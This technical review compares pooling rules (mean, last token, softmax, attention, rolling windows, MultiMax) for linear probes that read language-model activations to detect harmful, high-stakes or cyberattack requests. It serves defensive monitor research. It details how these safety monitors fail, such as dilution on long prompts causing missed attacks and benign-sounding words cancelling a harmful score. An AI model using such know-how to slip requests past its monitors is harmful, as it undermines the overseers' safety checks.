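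That optimal predictor uses two numbers from each token, its projection onto k\* and its projection onto v\*. A softmax probe uses only one number per token, so it cannot reproduce the predictor. Because the predictor with the lowest squared error is unique, the probe must have a higher error. Duranthon and colleagues do not make this comparison, but it follows from their result. This is the clearest theoretical case for learning weights and scores separately.

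The paper's main comparison is with linear attention, which gives each token a weight of 1 plus its logit and doesn't require the weights to sum to 1. Suppose a text has ten tokens and the marker raises the relevant token's projection onto k\* by five standard deviations. The best mean probe leaves 90% of the variance unexplained. Linear attention leaves 28%, according to the paper's formula, and softmax attention leaves less than 1%.

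### Whether training finds the right vectors

These results describe the best possible vectors, which training may not find. *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues, 2023) allows much more general data than the other papers, but it studies only the solutions that training tends toward and does not measure any gain in accuracy.

| Paper | How the query and value vectors are trained | Comparison classifier |
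|---|---|---|
| Barnfield and colleagues | In stages: one gradient step on the value vector, one on the query vector, then a full refit of the value vector on new data | Linear classifiers on the mean activation and on all activations end to end |
| Marion and colleagues | Jointly, by gradient descent on the exact expected error, with erf in place of the softmax | Best linear predictor on all activations end to end |
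| Duranthon and colleagues | Jointly, on a finite number of texts | Linear attention; for the best possible error, also two other weighting functions |
| Tarzanagh and colleagues | Mostly the query vector alone, with the value vector fixed; a joint result covers the best solutions under a gradually loosened limit on vector length, not gradient descent | None |

Barnfield and colleagues start both vectors at zero. The first gradient step moves only the value vector, which aligns poorly with the signal because the probe still averages over all the tokens. The second step applies the covariance update described earlier to the query vector, which then aligns almost perfectly with the signal if there are enough texts per dimension.

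The query vector may, however, point in exactly the wrong direction and give the informative tokens the least weight. Negative texts push it away from the value vector, and if they outnumber the positive texts, their push can be the stronger one. For logistic loss, Barnfield and colleagues recommend a large learning rate for the constant b in that case. This lowers b enough to make the probe's outputs for negative texts nearly correct, so those texts push the query vector less in the next step.

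When Marion and colleagues trained both vectors together, the value vector approached v\* much faster than the query vector approached k\*. Their proof that both vectors reach their targets, up to a shared change of sign that makes no difference with erf, assumes that each vector starts perpendicular to the other and to the other's target. Nobody can arrange this without knowing the targets, although random vectors in many dimensions come close. In experiments with general starting points, they recovered both directions consistently only when they gradually reduced the factor that multiplies the query logits.

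Duranthon and colleagues predict the error of joint training with the replica method, a standard but non-rigorous technique from statistical physics. Simulations with three tokens per text matched the predictions closely, and softmax attention had a lower error than linear attention at every setting they tried. With ten tokens, they also found an inferior solution in which the directions are reversed, so that the query vector lies along v\* and the value vector along k\*. They reached this solution by starting the optimisation there, while small random perturbations of the usual starting point led to the correct one. A probe that reached the inferior solution would have weights that track the evidence and scores that track the marker.

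Tarzanagh and colleagues show that, with the value vector fixed and a suitable starting point, the query vector settles into a direction that separates one token in each training text from the rest by the widest possible margin. Its length keeps growing, so the weight on that token approaches 1. How concentrated a probe's weights look in a heat map may therefore depend partly on how long training lasted and on any penalty on the query vector's length.

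The selected token can hold nearly all the weight even when another token in the text provides stronger evidence. Roughly, the theorem requires only that the selected token favour the correct label more strongly than the tokens closest to it in query logit. Tarzanagh and colleagues prove that gradient descent converges to the best token from any starting point, but their proof covers only a single training text whose other tokens all have the same score.

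### When learned weights should not help

If R of the S tokens carry equal evidence, a probe that averages only those tokens has a signal-to-noise ratio of √R·μ/σ, compared with Rμ/(σ√S) for the mean over all S tokens. Perfect selection therefore improves the ratio by a factor of √(S/R), which falls to 1 when every token carries evidence. In that case, putting all the weight on one token would lower the ratio by a factor of √S. The mean can do well even when a small fraction of tokens carry evidence. If 500 of 10,000 tokens each shift by one standard deviation, the mean's ratio is 5, and with equally common classes the formula of Barnfield and colleagues gives the mean probe an error of 0.6%.

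Separate weighting also helps little when the evidence is always in the same place. In Marion and colleagues' task, ordinary linear regression reaches the lowest possible error when the relevant token's position is fixed. A language model can create such a position by collecting a summary of the text in one token. Marion and colleagues tested this on synthetic sentiment examples, using the special classification token that some models add to a text. A linear classifier on that token was at chance before the first layer but highly accurate in later layers, including on texts with unfamiliar words and sentence structures. If the last token of a text holds an equally good summary, an attention probe can learn to put its weight there, but it will then only match a last-token probe.

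Weights also cannot help if nothing in the activations marks the relevant token. Duranthon and colleagues show that training can still find v\* in this case, because a training text's label fits the relevant token's score better than it fits the other tokens' scores. Once in use, the probe has no labels to compare with, so the best it can do is weight all tokens equally.

Separate weighting can do harm when there are few labelled texts. Barnfield and colleagues find that if the query vector is poorly aligned with the signal, the attention classifier can be less accurate than the linear ones, even with unlimited data for refitting the value vector. Duranthon and colleagues identify a range of dataset sizes in which the texts contain enough information to determine both vectors, but the best known algorithms of the usual type cannot find them. When the labels have no noise, the range starts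 at one text per dimension, or 8,192 labelled texts for activations of 8,192 numbers. It extends to larger datasets when the texts are longer or the markers weaker. The 8,192 figure assumes data that vary equally in all directions, so a probe on real activations may need fewer.

### What changes with real activations

Marion and colleagues acknowledge that their task has independent tokens, a fixed text length and only one relevant token. Duranthon and colleagues let the length vary, and Barnfield and colleagues allow several informative tokens, but both groups still assume that the noise is independent across tokens. In a language model, activations share context, which affects both the noise and the evidence.

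Correlated noise makes the mean worse at finding a single informative token. If the noise in any two scores has a correlation of 0.1, averaging cannot reduce the noise below 0.32σ, however long the text is. For 1,000 tokens, the mean's signal-to-noise ratio falls from μ/(32σ) to μ/(318σ), while perfect selection still gives μ/σ. Training can reduce this effect by choosing a value vector that avoids the directions in which tokens share noise.

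Mixing information across tokens can have the opposite effect. Suppose the informative token is the hundredth of 1,000 and each later activation retains a tenth of its evidence. The total evidence is then 91μ instead of μ. With independent noise, the mean's ratio becomes 2.9μ/σ, compared with μ/σ for a probe that puts all its weight on the original token. With a correlation of 0.1, the mean's ratio is only 0.29μ/σ. Which rule does better therefore depends on quantities such as the retained evidence and the noise correlation, which the theory takes as given and someone would have to measure in a particular model.

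Mixing also makes it harder to interpret a weight as the probability that a token is the relevant one. In the model of Duranthon and colleagues, exactly one token determines the answer, so this probability is well defined. When 901 activations all carry part of the same evidence, there is no single relevant token.

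## Accuracy comparisons on the same activations

In theory, learned weights help a great deal when one token carries the evidence and very little when most tokens carry some of it. Experiments can show which case is closer to real activations. In the cleanest design, researchers run each text through the language model once, store the activations, and use them to train probes that differ only in their pooling rule.

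The evidence such an experiment gives about separate weighting depends on which probe the attention probe is compared with. If it beats a softmax probe, which also weights tokens unequally, the gain probably comes from learning the weights separately from the scores. If it beats a mean probe, unequal weights help, but weights tied to the scores might have helped just as much. Beating a last-token probe is even weaker evidence, because a mean probe also uses the other tokens and might also have beaten the last-token probe. Most available comparisons use a mean or last-token probe.

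### Attention against softmax

McKenzie and colleagues trained both probes on the same activations, and so did Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*.

McKenzie and colleagues compared six rules on Llama-3.3-70B: the mean, the maximum, the last token, softmax weights, attention weights, and a rolling rule that averages every run of 40 consecutive token scores and takes the highest average. They trained each probe three times with different random seeds, using texts that GPT-4o had written and labelled as high-stakes or low-stakes. They tested the probes on six datasets from other sources, including clinical notes, conversations with tool-using assistants, and attempts to provoke harmful answers.

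Attention, softmax and the mean did best, and the last token consistently did badly. McKenzie and colleagues rate attention the best overall but call its lead over softmax and the mean small. Attention had the highest average AUROC, above 0.95, on the development sets, the labelled data they used to choose between designs. Softmax scored slightly higher than attention on the test sets.

This reversal may not reflect any real difference between tied and separate weights, because the gaps in both directions are small. McKenzie and colleagues picked attention for its development scores, and part of a winner's lead is usually luck when it is picked that way. The test average also covers two datasets that have no development set. On one of them, which concerns mental health, softmax did better than a fine-tuned language model with one billion parameters, and attention did worse. Another dataset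 has only 86 test texts, so an AUROC of 0.95 on it has a standard error of about 0.025.

McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the three leading rules did about equally well because only they take every token into account, and whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on context from all its tokens. According to the theory, unequal weights should help little in that situation. The maximum and the rolling rule nearly matched the leading three on one dataset of doctor-patient conversations, perhaps because a few specific words decide the label there.

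Pona and colleagues found a larger gap. They studied a cascade, in which a probe that takes little compute scores every text and passes some on to a model that takes more. Their probes were trained on the same GPT-4o texts, about 8,000 of them, and tested on data from four of the six datasets, but they used activations from layer 11 of Llama-3.2-1B, a model about one-seventieth the size. The table gives means and standard deviations over three training runs.

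| Probe | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.848 ± 0.020 | 0.728 ± 0.025 |
| Softmax | 0.810 ± 0.013 | 0.585 ± 0.010 |
| Mean | 0.810 ± 0.009 | 0.702 ± 0.014 |
| Mean, followed by an MLP | 0.811 ± 0.015 | 0.699 ± 0.007 |

Tied weights did not improve AUROC over the mean, while separate weights improved it by 0.038. The attention probe would correctly rank about four more out of every 100 random pairs of a high-stakes and a low-stakes text than averaging would. The MLP in the last row has far more parameters than a linear probe but did no better on the average activation, so the attention probe's gain is unlikely to come from its extra parameters alone.

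Among these studies, this is the best evidence that separate weighting itself improves accuracy, but it is not strong. The gap is about 2.8 times its standard error, but with only three runs of each design, a gap that large would arise about 6% of the time even if the designs were equally good. This calculation accounts for random variation between training runs but not for the choice of test texts.

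The softmax probe's accuracy is also suspiciously low, given that it ranked texts as well as the mean probe did. It reached only 0.585, and guessing would score 0.5 because half the texts are high-stakes. Many of its outputs must therefore be on the wrong side of the threshold. Tied weights could cause this. The training texts run to about 200 words and some test texts to thousands of tokens, and a longer text is more likely to contain a high-scoring token, which then takes a large share of the weight. If this raises the outputs more on some datasets than on others, it would also lower the AUROC, because Pona and colleagues evaluate on a pool that mixes the four datasets. Part of attention's lead might then come from more consistent outputs across datasets rather than better ranking within each one. McKenzie and colleagues average the AUROC over datasets, which removes this effect.

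Pona and colleagues also trained each design to predict how much the expensive model would improve on the probe's own answer. Softmax predictions had the higher rank correlation with the actual improvement, 0.497 against 0.329 for attention when the expensive model was strong, and 0.585 against 0.571 when it was weak. Each design had a different target, so these figures do not show that tied weights are better. The softmax version had to predict the errors of the softmax safety probe, and a probe that is wrong 41% of the time may well make more predictable errors. In the complete cascade, attention beat or roughly matched the other designs at most budgets.

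The two studies share their training texts and four datasets, so the most obvious difference is the monitored model. A larger model may spread the evidence over more tokens, which would make learned weights less useful. It may also be that all good probes on Llama-3.3-70B already score close to the best attainable. Neither study tests these explanations against each other.

Even a clear win over softmax would not show that an attention probe benefits from having different query and value directions. An attention probe also learns how sharply to weight the tokens, while a softmax probe has a fixed temperature, so the attention probe could win only because that temperature suits the dataset poorly. A softmax probe with a learned temperature would separate the two effects, but neither study reports one.

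### Attention against the mean

EleutherAI compared attention with the mean on activations from three layers each of Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B, two small models from Google. Eleven datasets cover tasks such as sorting news stories, recognising bank customers' requests and detecting jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). More datasets come from Neurons in a Haystack, an earlier study of individual neurons. EleutherAI held out 20% of each dataset for testing and published the accuracies as scatter plots, without an average gain.

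An attention probe with eight heads did better than the mean on most of the eleven datasets. A probe with one head gave mixed results. Going from one head to two helped about as much as going from two to eight. On the Haystack datasets, where the mean does badly, even one head improved on it.

The choice of optimiser affects this comparison. EleutherAI trained the attention probes for 500 steps with AdamW, and the mean and last-token probes for 2,000 steps with LBFGS, which uses an estimate of the loss's curvature to choose its steps. Training a mean probe is a convex problem, with no inferior solutions to get stuck in, and LBFGS suits it well. The mean probes did better with LBFGS than with AdamW. The eight-head probe beat the mean probes trained with AdamW every time, so using AdamW for everything would have exaggerated the benefit of attention. The single-head results were mixed even against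 these weaker mean probes.

Apart from its position bias, EleutherAI's one-head probe has the same design as the probes that McKenzie and colleagues and Pona and colleagues used. The more consistent gains from eight heads could come from better weighting or from a larger probe, since eight heads have 8 to 16 times as many learned parameters as a mean probe, depending on the number of classes. These explanations are hard to separate because the extra value vectors can only help if the heads weight the tokens differently. Eight mean probes added together are equivalent to one mean probe, because a sum of linear functions is linear.

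Learned weights also need more data. When McKenzie and colleagues varied the size of the training set, the mean probe did best on small sets, and the attention and softmax probes needed a minimum number of examples to reach their best scores. The attention probe's query vector doubles its number of parameters, but the softmax probe has as many parameters as the mean probe, so parameter count can't explain why it needs more data. Weighting may itself make learning harder, because a probe that relies on a few tokens averages out less noise, and early in training its unreliable scores also determine which tokens it relies on.

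Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the evaluation datasets improved both the attention and softmax probes. With more examples, both outperformed the best language model that McKenzie and colleagues prompted for the same task.

The largest gains over fixed pooling come from *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026). Its probes pool over tokens and then over layers, using one of three designs for both steps. Direct pooling takes the mean or the maximum. A "scoring attention gate" learns one query vector per layer for the tokens and another for the layers, and a linear classifier is applied to the result. The third design uses full self-attention, as language models do.

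The table shows F1 for the toxicity and safety tests and accuracy for the rest, in percent. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that belong to the class) and recall (the share of the class that the probe flags).

| Test | Direct pooling | Scoring gate | Self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat, Llama-3.2-3B | 73.53 | 80.49 | 84.51 |
| ToxicChat, GPT-OSS-20B | 77.36 | 79.23 | 86.17 |
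| ToxicChat, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 73.24 | 80.94 | 83.76 |
| ToxicChat, after training on WildGuardMix | 53.33 | 64.81 | 72.88 |
| WildGuardMix (safety) | 82.84 | 85.98 | 88.55 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 94.07 | 95.05 | 95.15 |
| SST-2 (short film reviews) | 92.29 | 94.42 | 95.39 |
| Emotion (several classes) | 69.18 | 84.58 | 87.68 |

The three designs rank in the same order in every row, but the gate's lead over direct pooling ranges from 1 point on IMDB to 15 on Emotion. The lead is 11 points when the probe classifies texts from a dataset it did not train on, which counts against the idea that learned weights merely fit the quirks of the training data.

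It is unclear how much of this comes from weighting tokens. The gate passes each query logit through a tanh function, which keeps it between −1 and 1, so no token can have more than e² (about 7.4) times the weight of another. In a text of 500 tokens, the most weight any one token can have is about 1.5%. The gate can shift weight between groups of tokens, but it cannot put most of the weight on a single token as an attention probe can. The same limit restricts layer weights much less because there are fewer layers. Llama-3.2-3B has 29 sets of activations, counting the initial word vectors, so one layer can have up to 21% of the weight.

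Direct pooling cannot favour the informative layers. An ordinary mean probe avoids this problem by reading one well-chosen layer. Meyoyan and Del Corro do not report a version with equal token weights and learned layer weights, which would show how much each kind of weighting adds.

The self-attention probe is the most accurate design in these tests, but its weights are also the hardest to turn into token contributions. It mixes the activations of different tokens before pooling them, so its output is no longer a sum of one weight times one score for each original activation.

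Attention also did worse than the mean in one clear case. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) took four probes that McKenzie and colleagues had described and trained them to detect harmful responses. They tested the probes on responses from Qwen2.5-32B, using activations from layer 48. In the table, "Caught" is the share of harmful responses that the probe flagged at a threshold chosen to give a 1% false positive rate. The next column gives the actual false positive rate at that threshold on the test data.

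| Probe | AUROC | Caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.982 | 89.6% | 3.9% |
| Last token | 0.972 | 73.7% | 2.5% |
| Rolling | 0.971 | 92.8% | 6.8% |
| Attention | 0.965 | 85.5% | 3.9% |

The attention probe has the lowest AUROC. The mean and attention probes happen to have the same false positive rate, so their miss rates are directly comparable. The mean probe missed 10.4% of harmful responses and the attention probe missed 14.5%. The rolling rule caught the most harmful responses but also raised the most false alarms.

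The results are less one-sided when the probe has to judge a response while the model is still writing it. In tests by Guan and colleagues, the attention probe first raised an alarm a median of 15% of the way through the harmful responses it caught, against 29% for the mean probe. It also raised false alarms on fewer safe responses (4.7% against 8.1%), but it caught fewer harmful ones (82.4% against 90.8%). The difference in false positive rates may explain some of the difference in how many they caught. The rolling rule, which uses a fixed window and one learned vector, did better than both on all three measures. It caught 91.3% of harmful responses, with a median first alarm 14% of the way through, and raised false alarms on 1.7% of safe ones.

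A harmful response is often harmful from beginning to end, which would favour the mean, although Guan and colleagues do not test this explanation. The high scores also leave little room for improvement, since no pooling rule can raise an AUROC of 0.982 by more than 0.018. Plain averages did nearly as well in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026), which averaged the activations over each response and fitted linear probes on 600 labelled responses per dataset. The probes reached 0.965 on BeaverTails, a set of prompts for safety research, and 0.886 on ToxicChat. A benefit from learned weights would be much easier to detect on ToxicChat than on BeaverTails.

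### Attention against the last token

Zeng and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison of attention probes with last-token probes. The probes predict whether a model's answer to a question about an image is correct, so that a system can send doubtful questions to a stronger model. The comparison covered three models and five benchmarks, with three seeds each. The table shows how much higher the attention probe's AUROC was than the last-token probe's.

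| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemma3-12B | Phi-4-Multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU (general reasoning) | +0.018 | +0.025 | +0.029 |
| A-OKVQA (everyday knowledge) | +0.021 | −0.006 | +0.041 |
| ScienceQA (science questions) | +0.025 | +0.049 | +0.052 |
| ChartQA (reading charts) | +0.039 | +0.038 | +0.043 |
| MathVision (visual mathematics) | −0.009 | −0.013 | +0.020 |

The attention probe scored higher in 12 of the 15 cases, and its average advantage across all 15 was 0.025. In the two MathVision cases where it scored lower, the gap was smaller than the variation between seeds. Both probes pass the pooled activation to the same kind of small neural network, so the attention probe adds only a query vector, which is tiny compared with the network's roughly 960,000 parameters.

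On A-OKVQA, Zeng and colleagues tested four fixed rules at seven layers of the Qwen model: the last token, and the mean over the text tokens, the image tokens or all tokens. The last token at layer 24 was the strongest of these baselines, scoring 0.820, while the best mean scored 0.772. The attention probe scored 0.841. It begins training close to a mean over all tokens, which never scored above 0.755, so its query vector must have learned something useful.

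However, a larger classifier got practically the same improvement from the last token's activation alone. As a control for a different method, Zeng and colleagues trained a last-token probe with about 30 times as many parameters. Its AUROC was 0.787 on MMMU, 0.839 on A-OKVQA and 0.861 on ScienceQA, compared with 0.784, 0.841 and 0.861 for the attention probe. Learned weights achieved the improvement with far fewer parameters, but their success does not show that the last token's activation lacked the information.

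The benefit also depended on the images. When Zeng and colleagues replaced each image in A-OKVQA with a written caption, attention's lead over the last token shrank from 0.021 to 0.001. With captions, the last activation may already hold a good summary of the relevant text, whereas evidence from an image may stay spread over many image tokens. The comparison cannot confirm this explanation, because the captions also changed the model's answers and therefore the labels.

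Degrading the images with noise, compression and blur lowered the attention probe's AUROC by 0.027 on average, compared with 0.053 for the last-token probe, although this test used a single seed. For the Qwen model, the attention probe led by an average of 0.019 when training and test questions came from the same benchmark, but by only 0.006 when the probes were trained on four benchmarks and tested on the fifth.

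Attention probes also helped Kantamneni and colleagues narrow the gap between ordinary probes and classifiers built on sparse autoencoders. This is evidence that the other tokens can contain useful information, but a mean probe might also have narrowed the gap.

On the Haystack datasets, EleutherAI's results were noisy and showed no clear advantage for eight-head attention over the last-token probe. The last-token probe is a limiting case of EleutherAI's design, so a perfectly trained attention probe would fit the training data at least as well. But a head's position number has to reach 4.6 to put 99% of the weight on the last token by position alone, and 500 training steps may be too few for that. An attention probe may also find another way to fit the training texts that works less well on new ones.

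EleutherAI concludes that attention probes mostly perform about as well as the better of the mean and last-token probes on a given dataset. This is useful when it is not clear in advance which of the two to choose. However, training both and keeping the one that does better on held-out examples would give much the same result, and the selected probe would use one vector instead of two.

### Differences besides the pooling rule

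The comparisons vary in what they test and in how many other things changed along with the pooling rule.

| Study | Attention compared with | What this tests | Result for attention | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues | Softmax | Separate weighting | Ahead on development sets, slightly behind on test sets | Stopping rule, final learning rate, learned sharpness |
| Pona and colleagues | Softmax | Separate weighting | AUROC higher by 0.038 | Learned sharpness |
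| McKenzie and colleagues | Mean | Any weighting | Slightly ahead, but behind with little data | Number of parameters |
| Pona and colleagues | Mean | Any weighting | AUROC higher by 0.038 | Number of parameters |
| EleutherAI | Mean | Any weighting | Mostly ahead with eight heads, mixed with one | Optimiser, training steps, heads, position bias |
| Meyoyan and Del Corro | Mean or maximum | Any weighting, of tokens and layers together | Gate ahead by 1 to 15 points | Layer weights, number of parameters |
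| Guan and colleagues | Mean | Any weighting | AUROC lower by 0.017 | Number of parameters |
| Zeng and colleagues | Last token | Use of other tokens | Ahead in 12 of 15 cases | Layer |
| EleutherAI | Last token | Use of other tokens | No clear difference on the Haystack data | Optimiser, training steps, heads |

Some of the other differences come from sensible tuning. McKenzie and colleagues tuned each probe's training settings separately. They let the attention probe go 50 epochs (passes through the training data) without improvement before stopping, but the softmax probe only 10, and they ended with a learning rate five times higher for attention. Giving each design the settings that suit it is fair if the aim is to choose a monitor, but less helpful for finding out why one design performs better. McKenzie and colleagues also warn that a more thorough search might change the ranking. Meyoyan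 and Del Corro tried about 100 configurations per dataset, and their self-attention probe had extra settings to search, such as the number of heads.

The evidence on classifier size is contradictory. Pona and colleagues found that a bigger classifier on the mean activation did not improve accuracy, while Zeng and colleagues found that a bigger classifier on the last activation improved it as much as attention did. Each experiment therefore needs to control for classifier size.

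A comparison on the same activations can still favour one rule, because the best rule can change with the layer. In the layer sweep by Zeng and colleagues, the mean over text tokens beat the last token at layers 4, 8 and 12, by 0.031 at layer 4. The last token was ahead from layer 16 on, and its lead reached 0.056 by layer 24, presumably because the model had by then gathered more of the relevant information in the final position. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 by cross-validation with an early probe design and then used it for all six rules, which may have favoured rules that resemble that design. Zeng and colleagues' attention probe reads the layer just before the one their last-token probe reads, but this probably matters little, since the last token's AUROC differed by only 0.002 between layers 20 and 24.

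The choice of fixed rule can also matter as much as learning the weights. On the concepts of medium difficulty in Agarwal's *PoolBench*, the window rule beat the last token by at least 0.042 AUROC, more than the average gain of 0.025 that Zeng and colleagues got from attention. These figures come from different tasks, and windows might do badly on questions about images. But Zeng and colleagues tested only means and the last token as fixed rules, and Pona and colleagues only the mean, so neither study shows that attention would beat a window rule. Guan and colleagues did test a window rule, and it beat attention in AUROC and in every measure of early detection.

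## Tests on very long inputs and production traffic

Most of these comparisons used texts of no more than a few thousand tokens, but Gemini accepts prompts of about a million. While building a detector of cyberattack requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kramár and colleagues tested whether probes trained on short prompts still work at that length. The plain attention probe failed badly. The probe they selected uses separate weights only within windows of ten tokens.

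### Training on short prompts, testing on long ones

None of the 3,175 training prompts were long. To make long test prompts, Kramár and colleagues added code from GitHub repositories to short requests. They placed harmful requests at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. The long benign prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

Every probe reads activations from a layer halfway through the model, and all but the linear probes first pass each activation through a small MLP. Kramár and colleagues trained each design with 100 random seeds and kept the seed with the lowest validation error. The validation prompts were also short, so the choice of seed and threshold did not take long inputs into account.

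The overall test error is a weighted average over nine test sets. A false alarm rate on ordinary traffic gets a weight of 50, because attacks are rare. Miss rates get a weight of 5, and false alarm rates on benign security questions that resemble attacks get a weight of 2. The published errors do not match these weights. Recomputing from the published rates reproduces the published errors if misses get a weight of 2, but a weight of 5 would give the plain attention probe an error of 7.3% instead of the published 3.53%.

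| Probe | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long traffic | Short attacks missed | Overall test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 6.18% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 3.53% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 2.38% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% | 15.31% | 5.35% |
| Attention in training, MultiMax in use | 0.0% | 43.97% | 8.35% | 21.93% |
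| Rolling-window attention (selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 2.64% |
| Rolling-window attention in training, MultiMax in use | 1.73% | 1.85% | 8.12% | 2.50% |
| Best design from the automated search | 4.76% | 1.72% | 9.74% | 2.53% |

The plain attention probe caught about 90% of short attacks but only 12% of long ones, and it raised no false alarms on 812 long benign prompts. We would expect this if length dilutes the weight on the harmful tokens and the threshold is still the one set on short prompts. Kramár and colleagues say that taking a maximum, as their alternative does, prevents dilution of the signal, which fits these results. They also say that softmax weighting suffers from "overtriggering" on long inputs, but that would mean false alarms, and their results show missed attacks.

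Adding long prompts to the training data reduced the misses to 1.34%, so an attention probe can handle prompts of this length if it is trained on them. But the training cost 22 times as much, because the activations of the long prompts don't fit in the accelerators' memory and the training program has to keep moving them in and out.

The way Kramár and colleagues chose the seed may explain part of the failure. Of the 100 attention probes, the one that did best on the test data had an overall error of 1.8%, lower than the 2.2% of the best rolling-window seed. Missing 87.88% of long attacks would alone add 1.5 points to the error, so this probe must have caught far more of them. Nobody could have picked it without the test data, but they might have found a similar one using a validation set with some long prompts. That would require running probes on long prompts, but not training on them.

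An overall error can also hide a failure of this kind. Earlier in the project, Kramár and colleagues gave misses a fifth of the weight they used in the end. Under that weighting, the plain attention probe had an overall error of 0.94% and the selected probe 0.88%. At those settings, the attention probe missed 92.21% of long attacks, while the selected probe missed 9.96%.

### MultiMax: the score selects the token again

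MultiMax removes the query vector. The MLP transforms each activation, and each head takes the dot product with its value vector to get a score for every token. The head then outputs its highest score, and the probe adds up the outputs of all heads:

f = Σₕ maxᵢ vₕᵢ

With one head, this is the zero-temperature limit of the softmax probe, applied to the transformed activations. The same score is used to select the token and as the evidence. Contributions are easy to identify because each head's output comes from a single token.

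MultiMax uses maximum scores, which filler cannot dilute, and it missed only 0.4% of long attacks. But its false-alarm rate on long traffic rose to 7.76%. Noise is more likely to produce a high maximum in a longer text. If the noise is independent and normally distributed, the largest of 1,000 scores is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 900,000 is about 4.8 above it. A threshold that suits short prompts is then too low for long ones. These excesses add up across heads, which may be why a version with 20 heads raised false alarms on 82.14% of long benign prompts.

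Kramár and colleagues also trained probes with softmax weights and switched to the maximum only at inference. With softmax weights, the probe missed most long attacks. Switching to the maximum eliminated these misses, but the probe then flagged 44% of long benign prompts. The two results may come from different seeds, since seeds were selected separately for each design, but the difference is far too large for that to be the main reason.

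Whether MultiMax improves on plain attention overall depends on how heavily misses are weighted. Attention has the lower published error, 3.53% against 5.35% for MultiMax. With the stated weight of 5 on misses, MultiMax would be slightly ahead, at 7.0% against 7.3% for attention.

### Separate weights inside a ten-token window

The selected design, which Kramár and colleagues call the Max of Rolling Means Attention Probe, combines the two rules. For a single head, it works as follows:

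1. The query vector gives each token a logit, and the value vector gives it a score, as in a plain attention probe.
2. For every run of ten consecutive tokens, the probe takes a softmax over the ten logits and computes the weighted average of the ten scores.
3. The output is the highest of these averages.

Each window divides its weight among only ten tokens, however long the text is. If one token's logit is 8 higher than each of the others, that token gets 99.7% of the weight in its window, compared with 0.3% in a plain attention probe on 900,000 tokens. A single noisy score is also less likely to cause a false alarm than in MultiMax, because the probe averages it with neighbouring scores unless that token's logit is also high.

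The selected probe is a compromise that misses 3.03% of long attacks and raises false alarms on 1.23% of long benign prompts. To check whether the improvement came from lucky seeds, Kramár and colleagues repeatedly resampled the 100 seeds and picked the best of each sample. The selected probe beat the plain attention probe in more than 99.6% of these comparisons. It beat the automated search's design in 51%, so the two performed about equally. The version that switches to MultiMax after training has a slightly lower error, but Kramár and colleagues did not choose it because its results vary much more. The differences among the leading designs also rest on few texts, since false-alarm rates of 1.23% and 1.85% on 812 prompts correspond to 10 and 15 false alarms.

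The windows limit what the separate weights can do, because a reassuring phrase cannot cancel a high score that came before it, much as in a softmax probe. In the earlier example, "jammer" had a score of +4, and the later words "research" and "purposes" pulled the attention probe's output below zero. Suppose nine more filler tokens, with scores and logits of zero, come before that request. A plain attention probe returns −0.63. The rolling-window probe has a window that holds "jammer" and nine fillers, where "jammer" gets 23% of the weight and the average is +0.93. Windows that include "research" have negative averages, but they don't affect the output, which is the maximum over all windows.

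A heat map also means something different for this probe. Each token's weight times its score is still its exact contribution to the winning window's output, and tokens outside that window contribute nothing. But the scores and weights together determine which window wins, so the weights inside it don't explain why the probe didn't select any of the other 900,000 tokens.

### Updating the output token by token

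The running sums described earlier let an attention probe update its output at each token without storing earlier activations. Let Aₙ be a head's output after n tokens and Zₙ the sum of exp(sⱼ) over those tokens, where sⱼ is the query logit. When token n + 1 arrives with logit s and score v, the probe computes

Zₙ₊₁ = Zₙ + eˢ

β = eˢ / Zₙ₊₁

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + β(v − Aₙ)

The output moves towards the new score by the fraction β, which is the new token's weight among all tokens so far. For the six-token request, with the logits and scores used earlier, the steps are these:

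| Token | Logit | Score | Weight on arrival (β) | Output so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| jammer | 1 | +4 | 0.73 | +2.92 |
| for | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | +2.30 |
| my | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | +1.90 |
| research | 2 | −2 | 0.56 | −0.30 |
| purposes | 2 | −2 | 0.36 | −0.91 |

The final output equals that of the full softmax. Because Z can become too large for the computer to represent, Kramár and colleagues store its logarithm. Each head stores two numbers, and computation grows in proportion to text length. The method works because the query vector is the same for every token. In a language model's own attention layers, each new token has a new query, so the model has to keep information about all the earlier tokens. For the rolling-window probe, the program stores the last ten logits and scores and the highest average so far.

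Because the output updates continuously, the result depends on when the operator acts. An operator who waits for the end of the request sees −0.91, while one who acts on any output above zero stops the request at "jammer". Acting on every intermediate output amounts to taking the maximum over time, so later words can't cancel an earlier positive output, even in a plain attention probe. Kramár and colleagues tested only complete inputs, so their error rates apply to the operator who waits.

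### What an automated search found

Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to search for a better probe design. In this Google system, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, and the system scores each version and builds on the best. The search started from an attention probe and tried about 2,500 architectures. An early success was MultiMax with a learned weight for each head, which the search found without being given that design.

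The best final program computes several features for each token and multiplies each by a positive number, called a gate:

u = (W₁h) ⊙ softplus(W₂h)

Here h is the token's transformed activation, W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and softplus is a smooth function whose output is always positive. The program keeps each feature's highest and lowest values in the text, and a linear layer combines them.

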